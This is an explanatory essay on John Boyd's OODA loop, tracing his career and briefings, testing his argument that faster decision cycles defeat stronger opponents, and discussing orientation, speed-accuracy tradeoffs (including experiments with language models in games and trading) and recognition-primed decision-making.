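# John Boyd's OODA loop and the choice between fast adaptation and prepared plans

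## John Boyd, his briefings and the four-step decision loop

People preparing for an uncertain future can work on a better plan, or on noticing changes sooner and responding to them faster. Most do some of both, but time and money are limited, so they have to choose how much of each to do. Armies, firms and emergency services all face this choice. So do governments that want to be ready for a crisis involving artificial intelligence (AI), when nobody can say in much detail what such a crisis would look like.

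John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel, described decision-making as a repeating cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, known by its initials as the OODA loop. The steps also feed back into one another. In a well-known argument for speed of response, Boyd claimed that the side that completes the cycle faster can throw even a stronger opponent into confusion. Business consultants, psychiatrists and sports instructors have since borrowed the loop, mostly in a simpler form than Boyd's final version.

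### Boyd's career

Boyd served briefly with the US Army in occupied Japan, joined the Air Force in 1951 and flew F-86 Sabre jets at the very end of the Korean War. He flew only as a wingman, protecting the lead aircraft. Hankins (2018) points out that he shot down no aircraft and never fired his guns in combat, though journalists have sometimes called him an ace. He completed 29 missions, according to Stephen Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, when a typical tour was about 100.

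Boyd's reputation as a pilot came from teaching. He spent six years at the Fighter Weapons School at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where he had a standing bet of $40 that he could get behind any challenger within 40 seconds. Boyd never lost the bet, according to Grant Hammond's admiring introduction to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), the posthumous edition of Boyd's briefings. In the evenings Boyd wrote the "Aerial Attack Study", the first manual on combat between jets. The Air Force rejected it at first but later adopted it.

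Boyd then turned to aircraft design. He and the mathematician Tom Christie worked out energy-maneuverability theory, a way of calculating how readily a fighter can gain or lose speed and height at each point of its flight. He ran the calculations on computer time hidden in dummy accounts, and found that every Soviet fighter could outmanoeuvre its American counterpart. The Air Force nearly court-martialled him for stealing the computer time, then gave him two awards for the results. At the Pentagon he helped make the planned F-15 smaller, decided it was still too big and expensive, and began work without approval on the lighter fighter that became the F-16.

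Boyd retired in 1975. For the next two decades he read military history and science, and turned what he read into briefings for officers, members of Congress, academics and anyone else willing to attend. Hammond estimates that he gave more than 1,500 of them. Some of the audience acted on what they heard. Boyd's associate Chet Richards recalled in *John Boyd, Conceptual Spiral, and the meaning of life* (2013) that Boyd worked with the group of Marines that produced *Warfighting*, the Marine Corps manual of 1989.

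### The four steps

In the simple form of the loop, a person observes by taking in information from the surroundings, orients by interpreting it using what they already know, decides what to do, and acts. Angerman (2004) explained it this way in *Coming Full Circle with Boyd's OODA Loop Ideas*, an Air Force thesis on the spread of the idea. The action changes the surroundings, so the person has to observe again.

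A driver on a residential street sees a ball roll out between two parked cars. Seeing the ball is observation. She can't see a child, but she infers from experience that one may be running after it, which is orientation. She decides to brake rather than swerve, and then she brakes. Now the car behind her is much too close, so the loop starts again. Boyd thought the same description fitted organisations, in which different people may do the observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.

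If the driver chose her route the night before, she has a *deliberate plan*, a course of action worked out in advance for an expected situation. *Adaptive capacity* is the sensing, skills, authority and reserves that let a person or an organisation respond to a situation they did not foresee. For the driver, that means a clean windscreen, practice at the wheel, permission to leave the route and enough fuel for a detour. She still needs the route to know where to go, but it does not help her respond to the ball. All of this has to be in place before she sets off. People who contrast planning with adapting can easily miss that adaptive capacity takes preparation too. An organisation that has neither trained its staff nor kept anything in reserve will not gain those skills or reserves by declining to plan.

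### Why Boyd is hard to quote

Boyd published nothing formally on strategy in his lifetime. He wrote one essay on the subject, of about 3,900 words, and put the rest on slides. *New edition of "Boyd's Big Ideas"* (2017), a post on Slightly East of New, the website where Richards keeps an archive of Boyd's work, puts the total at nearly 350 slides in six briefings. Boyd never meant the slides to stand alone, and for years he refused to give copies to people who had not heard him speak. For example, an early slide in his longest briefing, "Patterns of Conflict", has the heading "Examples" and three lines under it: the German blitzkrieg against France in 1940, the F-86 against the Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter in Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976. Boyd explained aloud how each case bore on his argument.

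He also kept rewriting. "Patterns of Conflict" grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours, and Hammond remembers Boyd agonising for weeks over a single word. In *Opportunity Lost*, the Marine officer Ian Brown (2021) counted 33 slide versions of that briefing and 44 of the later briefings in the Marine Corps archive that holds Boyd's papers. These don't include every change, because Boyd went on revising "Patterns of Conflict" long after its last dated version. Richards suspects, in a comment on Slightly East of New, that Boyd had lost his typist and had no easy way to update the slides.

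The recordings of Boyd's briefings are poor, and Brown compares their sound to that of a cassette recorder at the back of the room. Readers could not follow at length what Boyd told his audiences until Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025) provided transcripts. His spoken words sometimes change how his views appear. Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* (2021) presented Boyd as an uncritical follower of the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, but on the tapes Brown found Boyd telling congressional staff, around 1986, that Liddell Hart's book was "a lot of garbage". Robinson also charged that Boyd had ignored what former German generals told him in 1979 and 1980, when their answers contradicted his ideas. Brown replied that Robinson had judged Boyd by a 1978 version of the slides, which predated those meetings. That is a fair objection to Robinson's evidence, but it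 does not show that Boyd changed his mind, and Brown grants that the generals' answers raise real questions about the theory.

The record on the loop itself is even thinner, and Boyd's account of it changed over time, so any claim about what he said needs a date. He often wrote of operating "inside" an opponent's loop. But Richards reports in Slightly East of New's *Bookends* that in the 320 or so pages between Boyd's essay and his last briefing, he found only three places where Boyd named the loop on its own, none with a definition or a figure. Richards heard him brief it as a plain circle of four steps. As late as 1989, Boyd still described the steps as a sequence, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*. He drew the loop only in 1995, two years before he died, and the drawing has many more arrows than a circle needs. In his part of Brown and Osinga, Frans Osinga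 points out that Boyd never drew the simple ring of four boxes that now represents his work on many slides and websites.

### The works in order

Angerman, Osinga and Richards between them give these dates and lengths:

| Date | Work | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1976 | "New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat" | 24 slides | Quick changes of manoeuvre in dogfights |
| September 1976 | "Destruction and Creation" | Essay | How people build mental concepts and take them apart |
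| 1977 to 1986–87 | "Patterns of Conflict" | 193 slides | What winners in war have had in common |
| 1982 to 1987 | "Organic Design for Command and Control" | 37 slides | Leadership and cooperation in fast-moving situations |
| 1986 to 1987 | "The Strategic Game of ? and ?" | 59 slides | Strategy as interaction and isolation, the words behind the question marks |
| 1990 to 1992 | "Conceptual Spiral" | 38 slides | Learning and novelty in science and engineering |
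| 1995, revised 1996 | "The Essence of Winning and Losing" | 4 slides | A summary, with the drawing of the loop |

The essay explains why anyone would need a decision loop, though it does not mention the loop itself. Boyd argued that people survive on their own terms by forming concepts of how the world works and using them to make decisions, and that no set of concepts can match the world completely. Eventually what people see stops fitting what they believe, and they have to break up their old concepts and build new ones, often with material from an unrelated field. If that is right, it counts against any plan that nobody intends to revise, however good it was when it was written, and equally against responding quickly while relying on outdated concepts.

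"Patterns of Conflict" grew out of work on the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft. Boyd's colleague Pierre Sprey was helping to design it and had consulted German tank commanders and dive-bomber pilots of the Second World War. Boyd sat in on these conversations and became curious about blitzkrieg. After retiring, he read backwards through military history, from blitzkrieg to the infiltration tactics of the First World War and eventually to Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on strategy. Hammond thinks that reading in this order drew Boyd's attention to what had stayed the same. It may also have helped him to find in older wars what he had already seen in newer ones. Osinga, who is generally sympathetic to Boyd, acknowledges that Boyd picked historical cases to support patterns he had first noticed in air combat.

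In 1987 Boyd collected his existing briefings, the essay, an abstract and a one-page closing piece as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. His last two works came later. Richards connects "Conceptual Spiral", in which Boyd turned from war to science and engineering, with the end of the Cold War and Boyd's growing interest in business, especially in how Toyota made cars.

### Korea or the flight tests

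The usual account of the loop's origin begins in 1974, when Boyd set out to explain why American F-86 pilots had done so well in Korea against the MiG-15, which outperformed the F-86 on most measures. (Later historians have sharply lowered their estimates of the American margin.) In Angerman's retelling, Boyd settled on two features of the F-86. Its bubble-shaped canopy gave the pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls let him switch manoeuvres more quickly. American pilots therefore saw more and changed course sooner, until the MiG pilot was caught in a series of turns he could not escape.

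Boyd denied that the loop came from Korean air combat. Roger Spiller, a professor at the Army's Combat Studies Institute, had traced it there in a critique written in the early 1980s. Boyd wrote "No" in the margin and added that the loop "came from work and anomalies associated with evolution and flight tests" of the YF-16 and YF-17, the rival prototypes in the competition that produced the F-16. Brown, who reproduced the note, takes the anomalies to be differences in how pilots performed and perceived during the tests, and regards the Korean story as backwards.

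Richards writes that soon after Boyd retired, he took a small NASA contract to explain why piloted simulators gave different results from mock combat in the air. That work led to the 1976 briefing and its main term, "fast transient". *Fast transients?* (2010), published on Slightly East of New, explains that Boyd meant the ability to lose energy as well as gain it more quickly than an opponent while turning inside him. Until the late 1960s, designers had worked mainly on gaining energy. Boyd used the term to explain the simulator puzzle, the contest between the two prototypes and the F-86's success.

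The marginal note is strong evidence, but Boyd had a reason to attribute the loop to something other than Korea, because Spiller had just told him that classified information might undermine the Korean data. He also went on using Korea. Robinson found it as the leading example in a Boyd briefing of 1978, and again in briefings from the 1980s, by which time Boyd had stopped quoting a kill ratio. Still, the two accounts can both be largely true. Robinson's *OODA Loop or Coffee Break?* describes Boyd thinking first about the prototypes' test dogfights of 1974 and only afterwards analysing Korea. This order fits both the note and the briefing of 1976, which Boyd completed years before Spiller's critique. Most likely, the flight tests prompted the idea and Boyd later used Korea to explain it. His own combat flying probably contributed little.

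The idea also had fewer parts at first. In a 1977 Air Force interview, quoted in a reader's comment on Richards's *Bookends* post, Boyd spoke of getting inside an opponent's abilities to "observe, decide, and act". Robinson quotes the same three steps from the 1978 briefing. Richards dates the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" to the mid-1970s at the latest, but these two records suggest that Boyd added the fourth step, orientation, somewhat later. With only three steps, a pilot or commander has little to improve except observation and speed. Adding orientation accounts for someone who sees clearly and acts at once but misunderstands the situation.

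## Why acting faster than an opponent should win

Boyd's case for speed takes up only a few slides near the start of "Patterns of Conflict". It begins with a dogfight and extends to every kind of conflict one slide later. Boyd justified this generalization in a sentence or two, so anyone testing the argument first has to fill in the steps between acting faster and winning.

### From a turning fight to all conflict

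A *fast transient*, the quick change of manoeuvre in Boyd's 1976 briefing, can work by throwing away energy, a fighter's combination of height and speed. If an attacker closes in from behind, the defender can turn so hard that he loses much of his speed. The attacker, who cannot slow down or turn as sharply, flies past and ends up in front of him. In *Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a 1989 lecture at the Marine Corps staff college, Boyd explained that the change had to be quick because, in a fight among many aircraft, a pilot who spends too long on one opponent leaves himself open to another.

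The next slide applies the idea to conflict in general. To win, Boyd wrote, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". *Tempo* is the pace of one side's actions relative to the other's. Better still, he added, one should *get inside the adversary's loop*, which means acting so that the opponent's picture of the situation is out of date or wrong when the opponent acts. He reasoned that a side that does this looks ambiguous to its opponents, who cannot form a mental picture that fits what they face.

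The August 1976 version contains a maxim for both air combat and war: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." Slightly East of New notes that Boyd defined this precisely for air combat but left open what it meant elsewhere. An engineer can measure how fast a fighter gains or loses energy, but armies and ministries have no obvious equivalent. The nearest substitute is *cycle time*, the time from noticing a change to acting on it.

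Two slides later, Boyd described the aim as compressing one's own time while stretching out the opponent's. A side compresses its own time with clear observations, quick decisions and fast-acting weapons. It stretches the opponent's time by obscuring what the opponent can see and obstructing its actions. If this works, the opponent becomes confused, overreacts to some things and underreacts to others.

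Readers easily forget that Boyd's idea includes slowing the opponent down. When a listener in 1989 suggested that the idea did not require acting first, Boyd agreed and said, "I can be slow as long as I slow his down even more." He mentioned basketball teams that drag out play until a quicker team loses its rhythm.

### The argument as premises

Boyd never numbered his premises, but his slides and lectures support this version:

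1. Each side acts on a picture of the situation, which it forms from what it observes and what it already believes.
2. Each action changes the situation.
3. The slower side therefore acts on a picture that the faster side's latest actions have made out of date.
4. The mismatch between picture and situation grows, and confusion grows with it, until the slower side can no longer act as a whole.
5. A side in that condition cannot use its strength, so the faster side can beat a stronger one.

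"Destruction and Creation" argues for the first premise, which few people would dispute. The third follows from the first two by arithmetic, as long as the slower side cannot predict what is coming. The fourth is a claim about how people and organisations behave under pressure, and most of the argument depends on it.

### Cycles of four and six seconds

In a simple example, opponent A has a cycle time of 4 seconds and opponent B has a cycle time of 6. Each looks at the situation, spends its cycle working out what to do, acts, and immediately looks again. Both first look at time zero. A acts at 4 seconds. B acts at 6, but its action fits the situation as it was at zero, before A moved. B looks again, sees A's first move and responds to it at 12 seconds, but A has already moved again at 8. This pattern continues, so each of B's actions comes one move late.

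A has the same problem, but less often. Its second action, at 8 seconds, is based on what it saw at 4, and B moved at 6. Nothing changes while A prepares its first and third actions. Over the first 12 seconds, A acts on outdated information in one of its three actions, while B does so in both of its two. The pattern is the same if A takes 6 seconds and B takes 9. Only the ratio matters, so A can gain as much by slowing B down as by speeding up.

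B's lag does not grow, though. B is one move behind after 6 seconds and will still be one move behind after an hour. For the mismatch to grow, B has to get slower, and on Boyd's account confusion is what slows it. Suppose that each surprise adds 3 seconds to B's next cycle:

| B's action | Steady cycle: B acts at | Moves by A that B has missed | Slowing cycle: B acts at | Moves by A that B has missed |
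|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 seconds | 1 | 6 seconds | 1 |
| Second | 12 seconds | 1 | 15 seconds | 2 |
| Third | 18 seconds | 1 | 27 seconds | 3 |
| Fourth | 24 seconds | 1 | 42 seconds | 4 |

If B, the slower side, keeps deciding at the same speed, it is at a disadvantage but may well be able to cope. But if each surprise slows B's decisions, it soon responds to a situation that A has already changed four times, which surprises B again and slows it further. Boyd's prediction of collapse depends on this feedback.

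In the 1989 lecture, Boyd's evidence for the feedback was mostly an appeal to experience. He asked a student to imagine being 80 per cent loaded when a superior gives him a second task, and then being given another when he has no capacity left. Boyd said that a person in that position breaks down when his life is at stake. Most people will recognise the feeling, but its cause is the amount of work, which a slow opponent with large forces could also impose.

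Boyd listed the effects he wanted to have on an opponent as uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic and chaos. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (Price, 2023) treats the list as a spiral in which each condition is harder to recover from than the last, and argues that even uncertainty and doubt make the opponent's decisions slower and worse. Price acknowledges that Boyd's slides never describe a spiral. The order of eight words is weak evidence for a claim about how organisations fail. An organisation might also respond to a surprise by falling back on drill or by letting people nearer the events decide, and either would shorten its decision cycle.

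For the feedback to work, A has to be hard to predict as well as fast. If B knows that A alternates between left and right, B can act correctly on information that is one move old.

The faster side also needs one particular opponent to confuse. In a market with thousands of traders, a faster trader can profit again and again. But each of the others is responding to the market as a whole, so no single rival gets steadily more confused, and the faster trader's advantage doesn't grow as Boyd's argument requires.

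### Mass, strong positions and large moves

B may also choose not to react. If B holds the only bridge across a river, most of A's quick movements along the far bank don't affect it. B can ignore feints and wait for A's troops to reach the bridge, where numbers and walls matter more than cycle time. The second premise holds only for actions that affect something the opponent needs.

Boyd partly allowed for this when he required activity to appear menacing as well as ambiguous. But a feint is menacing only if the side making it could have the forces to follow it with a real attack. So a faster side can be weaker than its opponent, but not so weak that the opponent has nothing to fear.

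One large move can also outweigh many small ones. If B uses its 6 seconds to blow up the bridge, A gains little from having acted at 4. Deciding quickly also helps less when the action itself is slow and visible. However quickly a manufacturer decides to build a factory, construction may take years, while its rivals need perhaps a few months to work out what the factory means for them. Fast cycles help most when actions take no longer than the opponent needs to interpret them, and when a side can undo its mistakes.

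In the part of "Patterns of Conflict" on defending against a blitzkrieg, Boyd himself cautioned that many small actions across a wide front use up resources needed for the few large ones that decide the outcome. He added that commanders find it hard to pull forces out of local fights while the enemy is pressing them. A defence made of many quick local responses can turn into the war of attrition he wanted to avoid.

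The final premise, that the faster side can beat a stronger one, is the hardest to check because it requires a way to weigh speed against strength. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) provides one. It starts from the Lanchester equations of 1916, in which each side loses strength at a rate that depends on the other side's numbers and effectiveness. Numbers matter more than effectiveness in these equations, so a force half the size of its opponent has to be four times as effective to fight to a draw.

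The researchers then made effectiveness depend on who is ahead in the decision cycle. They represented the cycle as a circle and multiplied the effect of each side's weapons by two factors. The first measures, from 0 to 1, how well the side's decision-makers stay in step with each other. The second is (1 + sin *d*) / 2, where *d* is the angle by which the side leads its opponent around the circle. When the sides are level, the second factor is 1/2 for both. When one side leads by a quarter of a cycle, the factor is 1 for that side and 0 for its opponent, whose weapons then have no effect.

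In these equations, a force half its opponent's size can break even by holding a lead of about a tenth of a cycle, if the two have equal weapons and perfect coordination. In a cycle of 6 seconds, that is a little over half a second. Such a small lead can make up for so much strength only because Ahern and colleagues assumed in the equations that the side ahead fights better. Their model can roughly estimate how much a lead would help if it had that effect, but it can't show that a lead has that effect in a real war.

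### When speed costs accuracy

Deciding faster usually means deciding with less information or less thought. If one side completes a cycle every 6 seconds and the other every 4, they make 10 and 15 decisions a minute. A slower side that gets 90 per cent of its decisions right makes 9 right ones a minute, and the faster side matches that by getting only 60 per cent right. In general, the two sides make right decisions at the same rate when the faster side's accuracy equals the slower side's accuracy multiplied by the ratio of the shorter cycle time to the longer, here 4 to 6.

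That looks like a generous allowance for haste, but it counts wrong decisions as harmless. At 60 per cent the faster side makes 6 wrong decisions a minute, and the slower side makes 1. The accuracy that the faster side needs rises quickly once mistakes have a price:

| Cost of a wrong decision | Slower side's result in a minute | Accuracy the faster side needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 60% |
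| As much as a right one gains | 8 points | 77% |
| Three times as much as a right one gains | 6 points | 85% |
| Immediate defeat | 35% chance of surviving | 93% |

In the last row, the faster side has to be more accurate than the slower one because it takes the same risk more often. A pilot who can break off and try again is near the top of the table, while an official deciding whether to shut down a power grid may be near the bottom.

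Experiments with AI systems have measured this trade-off directly, because researchers can make a language model faster and less accurate in small steps. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this by storing more and more of a small model's numbers at lower precision. Each version played the fighting game Street Fighter against the uncompressed model, which took about 349 milliseconds per decision.

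The faster version won 72.5 per cent of its matches at 222 milliseconds and 80 per cent at 200 milliseconds. Beyond that speed, the loss of accuracy reduced its wins to 62.5 per cent at 192 milliseconds, 12.5 per cent at 178 and none at 153. Some of the extra speed was useless anyway, because a character in the game takes about 200 milliseconds to complete an action and the game can't use decisions that arrive faster.

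The same researchers also built a trading simulation from a day's prices of two shares, in which faster traders got better prices. Accuracy mattered more in this simulation. The largest model took 713 milliseconds over each decision and earned 26.5 per cent in the day, while versions of a model half its size took between 386 and 619 milliseconds and all lost money. Speed did help the large model up to a point. Compressing it to cut its decision time from 801 to 713 milliseconds raised its return from 23.1 to 26.5 per cent, but further compression, to 623 milliseconds, reduced the return to 12.9 per cent.

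These tests are small, with 40 matches for each pair of models and a single trading day. They support the premise that a slower side acts on outdated information and does worse as a result. They don't show whether the slower side collapses, because Kang and colleagues reported who won but not whether the slower model's decisions got worse as a match went on.

*Beyond Scaling* (2026) compared models in turn-based and real-time contests. Models that did well in turn-based contests often did worse in real time, where long deliberation was a handicap. But GLM-4.6, a strong reasoner, did very well in real time because it ran on highly optimised servers.

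A side can get faster without losing accuracy through better equipment or through practice, which works largely by improving orientation. Once it has made those improvements, it can only get faster by thinking less, and then the tradeoff in the table applies.

### Slowing down on purpose

Boyd had replies to several of these objections, since he never recommended speed alone. Soon after the slides on tempo, he named four qualities that let people shape a changing environment and adapt to it: variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative. Variety counters an opponent who learns to predict a side's moves. Harmony means fitting actions to one another and to the circumstances, so that a side doesn't confuse itself. Initiative means taking action rather than waiting to respond. In his introduction to the briefings, Hammond includes in rapidity the ability to judge when to speed up and when to slow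 down. Later in "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd again combined speed with other qualities, telling his audience to go through the loop "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity".

In one version of Ahern and colleagues' model, a side that suffered losses tried harder to stay ahead of its opponent. In one run, its decision-makers concentrated so much on the opponent that they fell out of step with each other, and this lack of harmony reduced the side's effectiveness almost to zero. The model is artificial, but a headquarters that reacts to every enemy move while its own units lose track of the plan would have much the same problem.

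Slowing down can also be the better strategy. Price gives the example of an insurgent who acts rarely, at moments of his own choosing, and keeps the initiative by outlasting a more active army. Robinson cites the German flying ace Erich Hartmann, who learned to assess a situation patiently and attack by surprise. These examples correct the popular version of Boyd, but they make his advice less definite. A commander can follow the rule "go faster than your opponent," but adding "except when it is better to go slower" makes it of little use until someone explains how to recognize those cases.

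In The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, Alastair Luft, a Canadian officer, borrows the idea of the half-beat from the martial artist Bruce Lee. A boxer might jab with his leading hand and then punch with the other. If each punch is a beat, the half-beat is the moment after the jab lands and before the second punch starts. The boxer is most open to a blow then, because he is between actions. Luft thinks that organisations have such moments too, and that a side gets inside an opponent's loop by striking during one.

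Lee described two ways to set this up. A fighter can move slowly until the opponent has adjusted to the pace, then suddenly speed up. Or he can move at a normal or quick pace and then deliver the last attack more slowly than expected. The opponent reacts too early, and the fighter hits whatever that reaction has left open.

Luft's explanation of why top speed can backfire fits the example of A and B. A acts at 16 seconds, before B has responded to A's action at 12. A therefore learns nothing from B about whether its last move worked, and its decisions start to depend less on what B is doing. Writing in The Strategy Bridge in 2020, Luft argued that the key was acting at the right time, not acting faster. A shorter version, *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (Luft, 2023), softens this claim and gives timing and speed equal importance. The softer claim is easier to defend, since a side too slow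 to use an opening gains nothing from spotting it.

In the circular model, as in Luft, a lead of a quarter of a cycle is best and a lead of half a cycle gives no advantage. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) also finds that a lead helps only up to half a cycle.

If neither side adjusts to the other, A gains a full lap on B every 12 seconds. Under the model's rules, A is then ahead for 6 seconds and behind for the next 6, so over time its greater speed brings no lasting lead. This happens because the model treats the cycle as a circle, on which being three-quarters of a lap ahead is the same as being a quarter of a lap behind. A curve that levelled off would have favoured the faster side throughout. A still benefits from being ahead first, since early losses weaken B for the rest of the fight. But the agreement with Luft adds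 little evidence, because the modellers had built the importance of timing into their equations.

Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, wrote the 2015 note *Speed versus Quickness* to correct the belief that the side with the faster loop always wins. He distinguishes speed from what Boyd called quickness. He imagines a slow side that spends months persuading a faster one to expect an attack in the wrong place. The slow side monitors how well the deception is working and feeds its opponent more false information where needed. When the real attack comes, the faster side rushes off in the wrong direction, and its speed makes the mistake worse. Spinney says this loosely resembles the Allied deception before the Normandy landings. He also warns against generalising from such an extreme example, and admits that the faster side might recover if the slower one failed to press its advantage.

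According to Spinney, Boyd would have said that the slow side had the quicker loop because it controlled the pace and shape of events. This answer defends the theory but makes it harder to test. If "quicker" describes whichever side controls events, no example of a slow winner can count against the claim that the quicker side wins. In the ordinary sense of the words, the slower side in Spinney's story won because it had prepared for months and kept checking whether its preparations were working.

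## Orientation, the step that speed depends on

In Spinney's story of a slow side deceiving a faster one, the faster side loses because its picture of the situation is wrong. People form that picture during orientation, the second step of the loop. In "Organic Design for Command and Control", Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Most of the speed also comes from orientation, since a commander who already understands what he sees has little left to decide.

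### The 1995 diagram

Early in 1995, Boyd mailed a pencil draft of the loop to Richards and asked him to turn it into a computer graphic. The finished drawing shows observation, orientation, decision and action from left to right, connected by three arrows marked "feed forward". Boyd added "hypothesis" under decision and "test" under action, because he regarded every decision as a guess that the action would check.

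Several more arrows lead into observation. Two bring in outside information and unfolding circumstances. Two feedback arrows run back from decision and action, so people take account of what they have chosen as well as what they have done. Another path runs from action into the environment and returns with whatever the action has changed. The last two arrows, both marked "implicit guidance and control", bypass decision and run from orientation, one back to observation and the other straight to action.

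Orientation has five parts: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience, new information, and analysis and synthesis, which means taking ideas apart and recombining them in new ways. Arrows connect each part to every other, making ten links. In Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), Richards recalls that he and Boyd argued mostly about these arrows. Boyd worried about the arrows from new information and previous experience to genetic heritage, presumably because learning doesn't change the genes people are born with. He eventually stopped distinguishing between the links and connected everything with solid arrows. Because the diagram allows every part to affect every other, it rules nothing out, which strengthens the criticism that the loop is vague.

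In his chapter on the loop in Brown and Osinga, Brown treats the five items as things a person can work on. Previous experience can include other people's, for example when football players study recordings of an opponent's earlier games. Brown puts sleep and diet under genetic heritage, which stretches the term but fits his point that people have to build their orientation before a crisis.

### Acting without a separate decision

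Boyd used the term *implicit guidance and control* for the way orientation guides observation and action without an explicit decision. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road may brake before she has thought about swerving. Her orientation also guides her observation, so she is already looking at the gap between the parked cars where a child might appear.

Boyd's last briefing is mostly about where such responses come from. It starts with what he called an implicit repertoire, the skills people have practised until they no longer have to think about them. People don't have time to practise everything, so they have to choose. According to Slightly East of New, Boyd drew the loop to explain how they choose and how they add to the repertoire when circumstances change.

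Groups can have an implicit repertoire too. Boyd thought that people who had faced many varied situations together would form similar pictures of events and could coordinate with few words. In a 1989 session that Brown and Osinga transcribed, an officer objected that spoken orders get garbled as they pass from person to person. Boyd replied that people who deal with one another often, and through more than one channel, can check each other's understanding. But he conceded that people who have not trained together need strict orders, which slow them down. A commander therefore cannot make a group fast just by ordering it to be, because the group has to prepare beforehand.

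Gary Klein, an American psychologist, found something close to Boyd's shortcut in research independent of the loop. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fireground commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. The commanders went back over 32 difficult fires step by step, and the researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. In more than 80 per cent of these decisions, the commander recognised the kind of situation he was in and knew from experience what to do. The researchers had expected commanders to compare at least two options, but they found signs of this in fewer than 12 per cent of the decisions.

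Klein called this *recognition-primed decision-making*. A familiar situation reminds the expert what to expect, which signs to watch and what action could work. If there is time, he imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems. If he finds any, he adjusts the action or considers the next one that comes to mind. He considers options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough.

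The expectations matter as much as the action. In a case that Klein made famous, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but the fire did not die down. The living room was also hotter and quieter than he expected from such a fire. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. His experience had let him recognize that his picture of the fire was wrong before he had a correct one.

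The percentages come from commanders' memories of hard cases, and people may forget options they dismissed in a second. The percentages also describe how the commanders decided, not how often they were right. Decision quality is easier to test in chess, because researchers can rate every move. Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall found in 1988 that cutting the time to about six seconds a move lowered the quality of weaker players' moves more than that of masters' moves. Even grandmasters make more serious errors when they play fast, though, as Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 when they compared grandmasters' rapid games with their slow ones.

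Klein's results support the arrow from orientation to action, but only for people with the right experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed on two conditions for trusting quick judgements. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person needs long practice with feedback to learn them. Firefighters usually meet both conditions, but people who forecast political events years ahead do not, however confident they feel. Someone facing the first event of its kind still goes straight from orientation to action, but may use a response learned in different situations.

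### Breaking up old concepts

In his last briefing, Boyd therefore set a second requirement, analysis and synthesis across many fields. Without it, he wrote, people cannot develop a new repertoire for change they did not foresee. He had described how analysis and synthesis work almost twenty years earlier, in "Destruction and Creation".

In that essay, Boyd starts with several concepts, each tied to its own set of parts. A person first separates the parts from their concepts, which Boyd called a *destructive deduction*. The person then looks for qualities that some of the parts share and uses them to form a new concept, which he called a *creative induction*. (Logicians use "deduction" and "induction" differently.) The person must be able to trace the new concept back to its parts without contradiction, and it must match what people observe. If it fails either test, they keep whatever held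 together and try again.

Boyd's usual illustration was a snowmobile. He asked listeners to picture skiers on a slope, a motorboat in Florida, a bicycle ride on a spring day, and a boy in a department store looking at toy tractors and tanks with rubber treads. He told them to keep only the skis, the outboard motor, the handlebars and the treads. Together, these parts suggest a snowmobile, with skis supporting the front, treads gripping the snow at the back, a motor for power and handlebars for steering.

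Spinney (2019), in *Evolutionary Epistemology*, adds that people who have taken the handlebars off the bicycle may still think of them as bicycle handlebars, which limits what they can imagine. They have to forget where the parts came from before they can see other uses for them.

The example makes the second step look easier than it is, because Boyd told his listeners which parts to keep. Spinney's version lists six parts for each picture, including chalets, a life vest and green paint. Taking one part from each picture gives 1,296 combinations, most of them useless. Spinney warns that most new concepts don't work well in practice. Even the right combination needs more work, since an engineer would have to connect the outboard motor, which normally drives a propeller, to the treads. Boyd's account explains why experience in several fields helps, but it gives no method for finding the useful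 combination, let alone finding it quickly.

### Gödel, Heisenberg and the second law

Boyd also argued that people can never finish this work. Once a concept fits, they lose interest in alternatives and turn to refining it. Their observations become more precise than the ones they built the concept on, and Boyd thought these new observations must eventually conflict with the concept.

That goes too far, because finer observations sometimes confirm a concept. By the 1820s astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws, worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to that position. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers tried to explain this with another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. The mismatch disappeared only when Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Refining the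 old concept worked for Uranus but not for Mercury, and Boyd offers no way to tell such cases apart in advance.

Boyd used mathematics and physics to argue that mismatches were inevitable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent system of axioms includes ordinary arithmetic, and a machine could list its axioms, then the system leaves some true statements unprovable. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency, although mathematicians can prove it by using assumptions from outside the system. Boyd concluded that people cannot check a set of concepts from within. His extension of Gödel's result is an analogy, not a proof, because an officer's beliefs about an enemy are not axioms with fixed rules of inference. Gödel's theorem also does not imply that a system gets worse with use.

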